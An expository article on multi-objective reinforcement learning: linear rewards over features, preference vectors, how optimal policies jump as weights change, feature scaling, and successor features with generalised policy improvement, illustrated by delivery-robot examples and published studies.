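# Steering a reinforcement-learning agent with a preference vector over reward features, and the limits of linear rewards

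## Reward features, preference vectors and the weighted sum

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, according to rules set by the designer. Most real tasks have several aims. A delivery robot, for example, should deliver parcels and save battery power. A common way to combine the aims is to measure each one separately, multiply each measurement by a weight and add up the results. The list of weights is the preference vector. Changing the weights can change which behaviour earns the most reward, and some systems can switch to that behaviour without further training.

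### The agent and its reward

The agent is the program that acts. At each step it is in a state, which describes its situation (for a robot, its position and remaining charge), and it takes an action, such as turning left. The environment then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is a rule that, in every state, picks an action or gives each available action a probability.

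Later rewards usually count for less. The designer sets a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, and multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. The return is the discounted sum over the whole run, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and the value of a policy is its expected return, which is the average over any randomness in the environment and the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

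None of this settles where the reward comes from. Reward features are measured quantities that the agent receives at each step. In highway driving, the example that Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. Write the features at one step as a vector φ and the weights as a vector w of the same length. The linear reward is then

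r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

A positive weight gives the agent a reason to seek a feature, a negative weight gives it a reason to avoid one, and a weight of zero makes the feature irrelevant. The ratio between two weights is an exchange rate. If the robot's weights are 0.75 for parcels and 0.25 for energy saved, one parcel counts as much as three units of energy. (The units matter, then. If an engineer starts recording energy in units half the size, every energy reading doubles, and the same weights now favour saving energy twice as strongly.)

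### Why the value is a weighted sum too

The feature totals of a policy π are the expected discounted sums of each feature that the policy collects from the start state:

v(π) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

Here the subscripts count steps, and v(π) is a vector with one number per feature. Abbeel and Ng call these numbers feature expectations. The value of the policy under any weights follows in two lines:

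V(π) = E[w·φ₁ + γ(w·φ₂) + γ²(w·φ₃) + …]

V(π) = w·E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] = w·v(π)

The second line can move w outside the sum because w is the same at every step and sums and averages are linear.

The feature totals depend on the policy and the environment, but not on the weights. The agent therefore has to do the hard part, predicting a policy's long-run effects, only once per policy. Evaluating that policy under new weights then takes only a handful of multiplications. A drawback is that two policies with the same totals have the same value under every possible w, even if they behave differently.

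### A commute, before and after breakfast

Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, an article from Google DeepMind, illustrate this with a walk to work. An agent goes from home to the office every day and gets a coffee on the way. One route has length 4 and passes a café with three-star coffee and five-star food. On a day when the agent is late and has already eaten, it cares about distance 50% more than about coffee, and not at all about food. The weights on distance, coffee and food are −1.5, 1 and 0, and the route is worth

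(−1.5 × 4) + (1 × 3) + (0 × 5) = −3

On another day the agent is hungry and cares about food as much as coffee. The weight on food rises to 1, and the same route is worth

(−1.5 × 4) + (1 × 3) + (1 × 5) = 2

The route itself has not changed. The agent chooses by comparing routes, so the rise from −3 to 2 does not by itself determine where it walks. The rival café has better coffee, a longer walk and three-star food. Hunger therefore adds 5 to the first route's score and 3 to its rival's, which shifts the comparison by 2 in favour of the first. Whether the agent changes its choice depends on how far apart the two scores were before.

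An agent that had stored only the number −3 could not make this update, because that number combines distance and coffee and leaves out food. It would have to learn the value again under the new weights. At the other extreme, an agent with a full map of the town could score every route under any weights, but in a complicated environment such a map is hard to learn and slow to search. Storing a total for each feature is a compromise between the two. With three options from home and three features, the agent stores nine numbers, while a single-value agent stores three.

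Rescoring has an obvious limit: it ranks only the routes whose totals the agent already has.

### A robot with three routes

For example, a delivery robot might have to pick one of three routes, with parcels delivered and energy saved as the two features. The table lists each route's feature totals and its value under three preference vectors.

| Route | Parcels delivered | Energy saved | Value at w = (0.9, 0.1) | Value at w = (0.5, 0.5) | Value at w = (0.1, 0.9) |
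|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Route A does well only on parcels, route B does well only on energy, and route C gets four-fifths of the best score on each. The robot should take A when nearly all the weight is on parcels, B when nearly all of it is on energy, and C when the weights are equal.

A total can be a fraction, such as 0.8 parcels, because it is an expected discounted sum. A robot that delivers one parcel immediately on four runs out of five has a total of 0.8. With γ = 0.9, a robot that delivers one parcel on the third step of every run has almost the same total, 0.81. The weighted sum therefore barely distinguishes an unreliable robot from a slow one, and a designer who cares about the difference needs another feature.

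Unless stated otherwise, the robot's weights are non-negative and sum to one. Fixing the sum doesn't affect the ranking of routes, because multiplying every weight by ten, for example, multiplies every route's value by ten. Non-negative weights suit features the designer wants more of, and features the designer wants less of can be included with their signs reversed. The hungry commuter's weights, −1.5, 1 and 1, break both conventions. Reversing the signs of the distance feature and its weight, then dividing all the weights by 3.5, gives weights of roughly 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

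*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) contains a close forerunner of this table. The agent is a guinea pig that can reach only one stash of food per run through a maze. One stash is pure hay, with rewards (1, 0), another is pure carrot, with rewards (0, 1), and a third has some of each, with rewards (0.6, 0.6). The paper considers three guinea pigs that differ only in their weights. Chester likes only hay, so his weights are (1, 0), and Milo likes only carrot, so his are (0, 1). Louis likes both equally, so his weights are (0.5, 0.5), and he does best at the mixed stash, where he gets 0.6 rather than the 0.5 he would get at either of the others.

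### Weights fixed before training and weights changed at run time

A designer can use a preference vector in two ways. The older and still very common way is to choose the weights first, combine the features into one number and train the agent on that number. The agent never receives the features as separate rewards, and training produces one policy for one set of weights. The alternative is to keep the features separate during training, so that someone can set or change the weights when the agent is already in use.

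*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how hand-tuning a single reward tends to go. An engineer building a reservoir controller assigns a large penalty to floods, a positive reward to power output and a smaller penalty to each step on which farmers go short of water. The engineer trains the agent, checks its behaviour, adjusts the numbers and retrains it until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this process semi-blind because the engineer tries a few weightings and never learns what the others would have produced. They cite two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study trained on a single hand-built reward and got acceptable results. The second compared several ways of combining the two aims, and some of the resulting policies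 were better than those in the first.

They also object that fixing the weights in advance leaves engineers to guess at trade-offs that properly belong to, say, a government, and discards information that would help explain a mistake. If a household robot breaks a vase, a single value function shows only that swerving had a lower value, by 3.451 in their example. Separate totals might show that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase, but with a 0.5% higher chance of bumping into the dog. The owner can then tell whether the robot misjudged the risk or the weights were wrong.

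Fixed weights can still be appropriate. Hayes and colleagues recommend an algorithm that learns a single policy when the designer fully knows the user's preferences and does not expect them to change. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) argues that special methods are justified only when reducing several objectives to one is impossible, infeasible or undesirable.

The clearest reason not to fix the weights is that preferences can change. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) give two examples in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. Water and food matter more or less to an animal as it becomes thirsty or hungry. A producer's production line stays much the same while the prices of its goods change, and the new prices are the new w.

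An agent cannot learn a separate policy for each of the infinitely many weight vectors, but a small number of optimal policies may cover them all well. Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005) observed this in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* and found it to be true in a network-routing problem and a version of Buridan's ass (the donkey that stands between two piles of food). For the delivery robot, if A, B and C are the only routes, three stored policies are enough for every w. Barrett and Narayanan then gave an algorithm that learns the optimal policies for all linear weightings together, so the agent can take new weights at run time without relearning. The computation grows exponentially with the number of reward components, though they thought five or fewer would be manageable. Natarajan and Tadepalli's method stored its values in tables, which is not feasible for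 problems that need a neural network or some other approximator. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) extended the setting to such problems.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of separating what will happen from how much it matters predates all of this work. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which describes a state by the states that are likely to follow it. For a given policy, the agent learns how often it should expect to visit each state in future, with later visits discounted. The value is the sum of these expected visits, each multiplied by the reward in the corresponding state. If the rewards change, the agent can recompute the sum without relearning the visits. In the terms used above, this is a linear reward with one feature per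 state, and the weights are the rewards of the states. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, explain that the scheme becomes unwieldy when there are very many states. Tracking a short list of features that many states share is a way around that.

Linear rewards came into use separately in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), one of which assumes a reward that is linear in known features. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could write down the weights for driving well, because a driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the curb and a slight preference for the middle lane. They had the agent match an expert's feature totals instead. If the agent's totals lie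 within a distance ε of the expert's, then w·v differs by at most ε for every w of length one or less. This includes the expert's own weights, so the agent can perform nearly as well as the expert even if nobody knows what those weights are.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning, studied by Natarajan and Tadepalli and by Barrett and Narayanan, started instead with weights that a person supplies and may revise. Barreto and colleagues combined these lines of work in 2016. They extended Dayan's successor representation from states to features, calling the result successor features, and paired it with generalised policy improvement, a rule for building a new policy from stored ones. They noted that the underlying decomposition had already appeared in the literature under other names.

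They also remarked that a linear reward is not a restrictive assumption. This is true in the sense that if one of the features is the desired reward itself, a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the rest reproduces it exactly. But a designer who could measure the desired reward directly would hardly need the other features. In practice, people choose the features first and the weights afterwards, so w can express only rewards that are weighted sums of those features. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as one of the main limitations of successor features, since a predefined set of features may miss important aspects of the environment.

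How much a preference vector controls therefore depends on two independent questions. The first is whether behaviour changes in proportion to the weights. Hayes and colleagues warn that doubling the reward for power output need not double the power. Similarly, moving the delivery robot's weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) does not change its behaviour, because route C is still the best. The second question is whether any weights express what the designer intended. If the neighbours mind a robot that is noisy at night, and noise is unrelated to parcels or energy, no setting of w will keep the robot quiet.

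## How the best behaviour changes as the weights change

Suppose an agent always finds the policy with the highest value under its current weights. No trained agent is quite this good, but this assumption lets us separate the effects of the weighted sum from the effects of imperfect training. As its weights change gradually, the agent's behaviour stays the same over a range of weights and then changes abruptly.

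### Where the robot switches routes

The delivery robot's two weights sum to one, so the weight on parcels, w₁, determines both. The values of the three routes are

A: (1.0 × w₁) + (0 × (1 − w₁)) = w₁

B: (0 × w₁) + (1.0 × (1 − w₁)) = 1 − w₁

C: (0.8 × w₁) + (0.8 × (1 − w₁)) = 0.8

Route B beats C when 1 − w₁ is above 0.8, that is, when w₁ is below 0.2. Route A beats C when w₁ is above 0.8.

| Weight on parcels, w₁ | Best route | Parcels delivered | Energy saved |
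|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | B | 0 | 1.0 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | C | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Above 0.8 | A | 1.0 | 0 |

The robot's best route stays the same when w₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.75, even though this triples the weight on parcels. When w₁ rises from 0.79 to 0.81, the robot switches to a route on which it delivers slightly more parcels but saves no energy.

The value of the best route never jumps, because two routes tie at the point where the robot switches. As w₁ goes from 0.79 to 0.81, the best value rises only from 0.80 to 0.81. In general, each policy's value is a linear function of the weights, and the best value is the highest of these at each setting of the weights. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the resulting function is convex, continuous and piecewise linear. An operator who monitors only the value could therefore miss a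 complete change of route.

Flat stretches also occur in practice. Deep Sea Treasure is a standard test problem in which an agent moves around a grid, receives a penalty of 1 per step and ends the run by picking up one of ten treasures, with the more valuable ones further away. In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a separate policy for each of 101 evenly spaced weightings of treasure and time. The 101 policies reached only eight of the ten best trade-offs. The researchers expected that choosing the weights more strategically would find the other two.

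### The shape of what an agent can achieve

The flat stretches and jumps have a geometric cause. A problem with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. We can plot each policy's feature totals as a point, with one axis per feature. If an agent tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose between two policies, its expected totals lie on the straight line between their points. By mixing more policies in other proportions, it can reach any point in the shape that the points enclose. This shape is a convex polytope, which has flat sides, finitely many corners and no dents. With two features, it is a polygon.

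Every policy's expected totals lie within this shape, even if the policy randomises at every step. Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, explain why for runs of a fixed length. The agent could make all its random draws before the run starts, with the same effect. Its policy is therefore a mixture of deterministic policies, and its expected totals are the average of theirs, weighted by the same probabilities.

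Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, take another approach, which also covers runs that never end. They look at the fraction of time a policy spends taking each action in each state. These fractions cannot be negative, they sum to one, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These constraints are linear, so the possible fractions form a polytope whose corners are the deterministic policies. Feature totals are weighted sums of the fractions, so they form a polytope too. Luo and Pappas use long-run averages, while Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove the equivalent result for discounted totals, assuming that a run has some chance of starting in every state.

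A preference vector w selects a corner of this polytope. With two features, the polytope is a polygon, and points with the same value under w lie on a line at right angles to w. Sliding the line in the direction of w raises the value, so the last point of the polygon it touches is the best one. That point is a corner, unless the line is parallel to the last side it reaches, in which case all points on that side are equally good, including both corners. Tilting w slightly also tilts the line, but the last point it touches is usually still the same corner. The best corner changes only when the line rotates past being parallel to one of the two sides that meet there.

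The robot's polygon is a triangle with corners at A, B and C. The side from C to A runs from (0.8, 0.8) to (1.0, 0), and the weight vector at right angles to it is (0.8, 0.2), which is exactly where the robot switches between those routes. A point partway along this side, such as the (0.9, 0.4) that comes from choosing C and A half the time each, is a best choice only at those weights, and even there it only ties with the corners. (In some problems, good compromises are never the best choice under any weights.)

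The weights that favour a given corner form a single region with flat borders, because the corner must satisfy one linear inequality against each rival. If route C is best at two weight vectors, it is also best at every weight vector on the line between them. So if an optimal agent behaves the same way at two settings, an operator can assume it behaves that way at every setting on the line between them.

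The number of corners varies by problem. In a three-by-three grid with two features, Brantley and colleagues plot what an agent can achieve from the top-left square and find five corners, each optimal for a different reward. One corner is the policy of always going down, which is best under weights of (−1, −1).

Li and colleagues prove that the policies on either side of a border, which are neighbouring corners, almost always differ in the action taken in just one state. The exceptions are coincidences that vanish if the rewards or transition probabilities change slightly. This makes the corners much easier to find. A problem with 8 states and 7 actions has 5,764,801 deterministic policies, but each policy has only 48 others that differ from it in one state. Li and colleagues solve the problem once, for arbitrary positive weights, and then move from corner to corner by checking the policies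 that differ in one state.

A small change in the policy can still change the robot's behaviour a lot. Its three routes might differ only in which way it turns as it leaves the depot, but everything afterwards depends on that turn. In other problems, the frontier of best trade-offs has many corners close together, and behaviour changes gradually. Luo and Pappas study one in which a sensor must decide when to spend energy on sending its estimate of a changing system to a receiver. Each corner is a rule that starts transmitting at a certain threshold, and neighbouring corners differ in one state, so changing the weights moves the threshold one state at a time.

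Policies at closely spaced corners may still act very differently, because their totals only summarise their behaviour. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) warns of this problem and proposes automatically flagging pairs of policies with nearly the same totals but very different behaviour, so that a person can inspect them.

### What raising a weight guarantees

An optimal agent does offer one guarantee about the direction of change. Let v be the feature totals of a best policy under weights w, and let v′ be those of a best policy under weights w′. Each policy is at least as good as the other under its own weights:

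w·v ≥ w·v′

w′·v′ ≥ w′·v

Adding the two inequalities and collecting the terms on one side gives

(w′ − w)·(v′ − v) ≥ 0

Suppose w′ differs from w only in the weight on feature i, which is higher by δ. Every other entry of w′ − w is zero, so the inequality reduces to δ(v′ᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0. The total of feature i therefore rises or stays the same. The proof assumes nothing about the environment, so it also applies to an agent that can only choose the best policy from a short list.

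With two features and positive weights, a change in the weights that raises one feature's total cannot also raise the other's. If both totals had risen, the new policy would have been better under the old weights too. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) proves this two-feature result for costs, which an agent minimises.

With three or more features, the other totals can rise or fall. Suppose the robot's designer adds quietness as a third feature and the robot has only two routes. Route D has totals of 0.6 for parcels, 1.0 for energy and 0 for quietness. Route E has totals of 0.4, 0 and 1.0.

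| Weights on parcels, energy and quietness | Value of D | Value of E | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.48 | 0.52 | E |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.72 | 0.68 | D |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.62 | 0.38 | D |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.46 | 0.54 | E |

From the first row to the second, the weight on parcels rises and the other weights stay the same. The robot switches from E to D, and its parcel total rises from 0.4 to 0.6, as the proof requires. But its energy total also rises, from 0 to 1.0, and its quietness total falls from 1.0 to 0, so someone who wanted a few more deliveries would get a much noisier robot. If the original weight on parcels was not negative, the only restriction on the other features is that their weighted sum cannot rise. Here it falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

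In the last two rows, the weights sum to one and the weight on parcels triples from 0.2 to 0.6, but the parcel total falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The guarantee does not apply because the extra weight on parcels came entirely from the energy weight, which made quietness count for more relative to energy. If the designer had shrunk the energy and quietness weights in the same proportion, the parcel total could not have fallen. This matters for any control panel whose sliders must add up to 100%.

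De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) note in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that people often tacitly assume each feature's total rises and falls with its own weight. When the weights sum to one, this is true of an optimal agent with two features but can fail with three, so an agent that violates it in a test is not necessarily badly trained.

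### Weights depend on the scale of the features

Because a weight applies to each unit of a feature, it does not measure how important the feature is. Suppose that an engineer scores each delivery as 20 points instead of 1. The routes' totals become (20, 0) for A, (0, 1.0) for B and (16, 0.8) for C, and their values are

A: 20w₁

B: 1 − w₁

C: 16w₁ + 0.8(1 − w₁) = 0.8 + 15.2w₁

Route B now beats C only when w₁ is below 0.2/16.2, or about 0.012, and A beats C when w₁ is above 0.8/4.8, or about 0.167. At equal weights, A scores 10, C scores 8.4 and B scores 0.5, so the robot takes A and stops saving energy. The routes and weights are the same, but the robot now acts as it would have with weights of roughly (0.95, 0.05) before the rescaling.

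Abdolmaleki and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment on an agent that chooses once between three actions. With the original rewards, the agent chose "up" under equal weights, "right" under weights of (0.9, 0.1) and "left" under weights of (0.1, 0.9). They then multiplied the first reward by 20. The agent now favoured "right", the best action for the first reward, under equal weights and even under weights of (0.1, 0.9), which were meant to favour the second reward. The effect is a little less extreme for the robot, which still takes the compromise route C at (0.1, 0.9).

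In practice, reward features rarely have comparable units. A vacuuming robot might measure the area it cleans in square feet, its power use in kilowatt-hours and the strain on its motors in newtons. Abdolmaleki and colleagues point out that someone who knows exactly what they want from such a robot still has to find the weights by trial and error.

An obvious fix is to put all the features on a common scale. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales each feature's return to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest returns seen so far in training. The drawback is that the effect of the weights then depends on what the agent has found. If the lowest parcel total is zero and the robot finds a route that doubles the highest, each parcel counts for half as much under the same weights.

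A feature's influence on the ranking of options depends on its weight and on how much the feature varies between those options, rather than on its average size. Adding 100 to the parcel total of every route would leave the ranking unchanged. *ParetoSlider* (2026), a paper on training image generators, analyses methods that add up the weighted rewards and then divide by the spread of the sum. In these methods, the effective weight of each reward is its stated weight multiplied by its standard deviation, up to a common factor. Two rewards with equal weights and standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 would therefore count in a ratio of 20 to 1. *APEX* (2026) describes the same imbalance and adds that changing the weights partway through training can also change the size of the learning steps. Normalising each reward separately before weighting it avoids the imbalance.

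Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace the weights with limits on how far each feature can pull the policy away from its previous version in one update. A feature with a higher limit has more influence, and multiplying its reward by 20 makes no difference, because the limit applies to the change in the policy. In the three-action problem, the agent learned the same policies before and after the rescaling. In a harder task, a simulated humanoid had to run fast while using little energy. Agents trained with limits still ran well when the energy penalty was ten times larger, but agents trained with weights no longer did. However, a limit does not correspond to an exchange rate between the features, so nobody can use it to work out how much energy a parcel is worth. Covering the range of trade-offs also took many training runs.

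Limits also produced policies that mixed actions, whereas training with weights quickly put all the probability on a single action. As the researchers raised the second feature's limit from 0 to 0.01, the policy went from always choosing "right", to splitting between "right" and "up", to always choosing "up".

### Jumps and how to smooth them

Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) give a simple example of a jump in the best policy in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*. An agent on a grid receives a reward of c times its horizontal position, so it should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. The best policy depends only on the sign of c and reverses when c passes through zero. They describe the link between rewards and optimal policies as "piece-wise continuous with sparse discontinuities".

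Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that the policy can jump wherever two actions tie for best. Suppose the agent picks a₁ in a state where a₁ and a₂ are equally good. Xu starts from the table of values that the agent gets by taking each action in each state and acting optimally afterwards. Adding a small amount ε to the entry for a₂ makes it the only best action in that state, and Xu then works backwards to find rewards that would produce the altered table. The reward for an action is its value minus the value of what follows, discounted by γ, so the new rewards differ from the old ones by at most ε(1 + γ). As ε shrinks towards zero, the rewards approach the originals but the agent still picks a₂, so the policy jumps at the original rewards. Choosing at random between tied actions does not prevent this. If m actions tie and the agent picks each equally often, the probability of a₂ jumps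 from 1/m to 1.

The optimal values are much more stable than the best behaviour. If no reward changes by more than x, no optimal value changes by more than x/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of a change of x at every step.

Xu's proof allows the rewards to change in any way, while a preference vector can produce only weighted sums of the features. Two tied policies with identical feature totals stay tied under every w, so changing the weights can't cause a jump between them. If their totals differ, a small change in w can make the best policy jump from one to the other. Routes C and A tie at w₁ = 0.8 and have different totals, so the robot does switch between them as w₁ crosses 0.8.

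Jumps can be useful because, when several policies are equally good, a tiny weight on one more feature is enough to choose between them. Xu's example is a language model trained to reason at a requested length, with a penalty of only 0.0003 for each token (a word or piece of a word) by which it misses the target. The model learns to keep to the length without becoming less accurate.

Xu also reports an experiment on two versions of a large model that handles text and images. Both were trained on the same data with three reward models, but the safety reward model was slightly different for each version. Their scores differed widely on several tests of safety and human values. This fits the theory, but Xu compares only one training run of each version, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the difference.

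A standard way to remove the jumps is entropy regularisation, which gives the agent a bonus at each step of α times the entropy of its policy. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The best policy is then a softmax with temperature α, meaning that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q now includes future bonuses. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than x, the probability of any action changes by at most x/(2α(1 − γ)). This bound is fairly loose. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 it is 50x, so a change of 0.01 in the rewards could still change an action's probability by as much as 0.5.

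If the robot's only decision is which route to take, and it chooses using a softmax over the route values with a temperature of 0.1, then at equal weights it picks C 91% of the time, and A and B about 4.5% each. At w₁ = 0.79 it picks C 52% of the time and A 47%, and at w₁ = 0.81 it picks A about 52% of the time and C about 47%. Crossing the threshold between these weights shifts about 5% of the robot's runs from C to A, whereas without the softmax it shifts all of them.

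The softmax robot's randomness has two drawbacks. At equal weights, its average value is 0.77 instead of 0.80 because it sometimes takes a worse route at random. It also starts to change its behaviour well before the threshold. At w₁ = 0.79, its energy total has already fallen to 0.42, while a strictly optimal robot's is still 0.8. Xu adds that a smoothed policy can be less decisive and may give some probability to subtly flawed actions that score nearly as well as the best one.

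The amount of smoothing also depends on the scale of the features. When parcels are multiplied by 20, moving w₁ away from the threshold widens the gap in value between A and C 4.8 times as fast, so at the same temperature the switch between them is 4.8 times as sharp. The switch between B and C is about sixteen times as sharp. A designer who rescales a feature therefore has to reset the temperature as well as the weights.

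## Computing a behaviour for new weights from stored policies

An agent could train from scratch whenever someone changes its weights, but training can take hundreds of thousands of steps. Barreto and colleagues proposed a way to reuse earlier training instead:

1. Pick a few weight vectors and train a base policy for each.
2. Learn the successor features of every base policy.
3. When new weights arrive, multiply them into the stored successor features to get the value of each action under each base policy.
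4. In every state, take the action with the highest of these values.

The first two steps are slow, but the agent does them only once. The last two take a little arithmetic per decision. The resulting policy is never worse than any of the base policies, but a better policy may exist.

### Learning successor features

The feature totals v(π) describe a whole run from the start state. To choose actions along the way, the agent needs the same information for every state and for every action it could take there. The successor features ψ^π(s, a) are the expected discounted sums of the features when the agent is in state s, takes action a and follows policy π from then on:

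ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

The first action doesn't have to be the one π would choose. Let Q^π(s, a) be the expected return in the same situation. If the reward is linear, the argument that gave V(π) = w·v(π) also gives

Q^π(s, a) = w·ψ^π(s, a)

Successor features also have a recursive form. What the agent collects from now on is what it collects at this step plus, discounted by γ, what it collects from the next state s′:

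ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γψ^π(s′, π(s′))]

This is a Bellman equation, the standard starting point for learning values, with a vector of features in place of the reward. The agent can therefore learn ψ by temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate after each step using the estimate for the next state:

ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + α[φ + γψ(s′, π(s′)) − ψ(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose the delivery robot's current estimate for turning left is 0.5 parcels delivered and 0.2 units of energy saved. It turns left, delivers nothing and saves 0.1 units of energy, and its estimate for the next state is (0.8, 0.3). With γ = 0.9, the new target is (0, 0.1) + 0.9 × (0.8, 0.3) = (0.72, 0.37). With α = 0.1, the robot moves its estimate a tenth of the way to the target, to (0.522, 0.217).

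The update uses the action that π would take in s′, even if the agent takes a different one. One step of experience can therefore improve the successor features of several policies. In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues used every step to train four sets of successor features at once.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning already used ψ under another name. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) point out in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* that if we treat each feature as a separate objective, ψ is exactly the vector of action values that multi-objective methods learn. Algorithms for successor features therefore work in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and vice versa.

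Successor features remain valid when the weights change, but not when the environment changes, such as when a road closes. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) measured the effect of such changes on grids where moves have random outcomes. After training on four grids, a network that received the weights but no information about the grid's transitions predicted values with an average error of 0.131. A network trained on the same grids that also received their transition parameters had a substantially lower error.

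### Choosing actions by generalised policy improvement

Generalised policy improvement (GPI) turns the stored successor features into a policy. If the base policies are π₁ to πₙ, the agent in state s takes the action a that maximises

maxᵢ w·ψ^πᵢ(s, a)

A robot with three base policies, four available actions and two features has 24 stored numbers for its current state. It uses the weights w to combine them into twelve values, one for each pairing of a policy with an action, and takes the action with the highest value. It repeats the comparison in the next state, so it can start out acting as one base policy would and switch to another partway. If the agent isn't given w but can observe its rewards, it can estimate w by fitting the rewards to the features.

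The GPI theorem states that if the successor features are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every base policy, from every state and after every first action:

Q^GPI(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a)

To see why, suppose the agent takes action a, chooses its next action by GPI, and then follows whichever base policy is best after that choice. GPI picks the action with the highest value under any base policy, so from the next state onward this plan is worth at least as much as following any single base policy. The whole plan is therefore worth at least as much as taking a and then following the best single base policy.

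Making two choices by GPI before following a base policy is at least as good as making one, by the same argument applied one step later. Three choices are at least as good as two, and so on. As the number of GPI choices grows, discounting reduces the effect of everything after the last one, so the value approaches that of using GPI for the whole run.

This argument does not use the weights on which the base policies were trained. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the theorem only for new weights that are a linear combination of the training weights, but the original theorem has no such condition. The base policies also do not have to be optimal for anything.

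Learned successor features are never exact. If every estimated value is within ε of the true one, the combined policy could be worse than the best base policy by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when γ = 0.9. Overestimates are a particular problem because GPI selects the action with the highest estimate, so one badly overrated action is enough to cause a bad choice. Barreto and colleagues dealt with this by continuing to train whichever stored successor features produced the highest value. With neural networks, they also shifted all the rewards above zero, which helped to keep the random outputs of untrained networks from being the highest estimates.

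### How far the result can be from optimal

Matching the best base policy is not much of an achievement if all the base policies are bad. When each πⱼ is optimal for its own training weights wⱼ, there is also a limit on how far GPI can fall below the optimal value Q* for the new weights:

Q*(s, a) − Q^GPI(s, a) ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) × (φ_max × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

Here φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector at any step, and minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new weights to the nearest training weights. The first term in the brackets accounts for performance lost by training for different weights, and ε for performance lost to estimation errors.

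The first term comes from comparing rewards. Replacing wⱼ with w changes the reward at any step by at most δ = φ_max‖w − wⱼ‖, so the optimal value and the value of πⱼ each change by at most δ/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the optimal value rises by that amount and the value of πⱼ falls by it, leaving a gap of 2δ/(1 − γ) between them. GPI does at least as well as πⱼ, apart from the penalty for estimation errors.

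The bound supports training a new base policy only when the new weights are far from all the old ones. It is usually far too pessimistic as a forecast of performance. Suppose the robot has base policies for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and receives equal weights. The distance to either is about 0.71, so with γ = 0.9 and φ_max = 1 the bound on the loss is about 14, although no route is worth more than 1.

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) adds a third error term for rewards that no weighting of the features reproduces exactly. Storing more base policies reduces the first term and more training reduces ε, but neither affects the third. The paper also compares GPI with methods that avoid some of these errors by design, in a grid small enough to compute every term. The total errors were similar, because a method that removed one kind of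 error had more of another.

### The original experiments

Barreto and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated space of four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal that gave a reward of 1, and could pick up twelve objects from three classes on the way. Every 20,000 steps, the researchers drew a new random reward between −1 and 1 for each class, so an object worth collecting in one task might be worth avoiding in the next. In each of 250 such tasks, the agent learned new successor features and used GPI over all those it had stored.

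They compared it with ordinary Q-learning, which learned every task from scratch, and with an older method that randomly picks past policies to reuse, favouring those that have scored well. Averaged over 30 runs, the older method earned about twice as much reward as Q-learning, and the agent with successor features earned more than twice as much as the older method.

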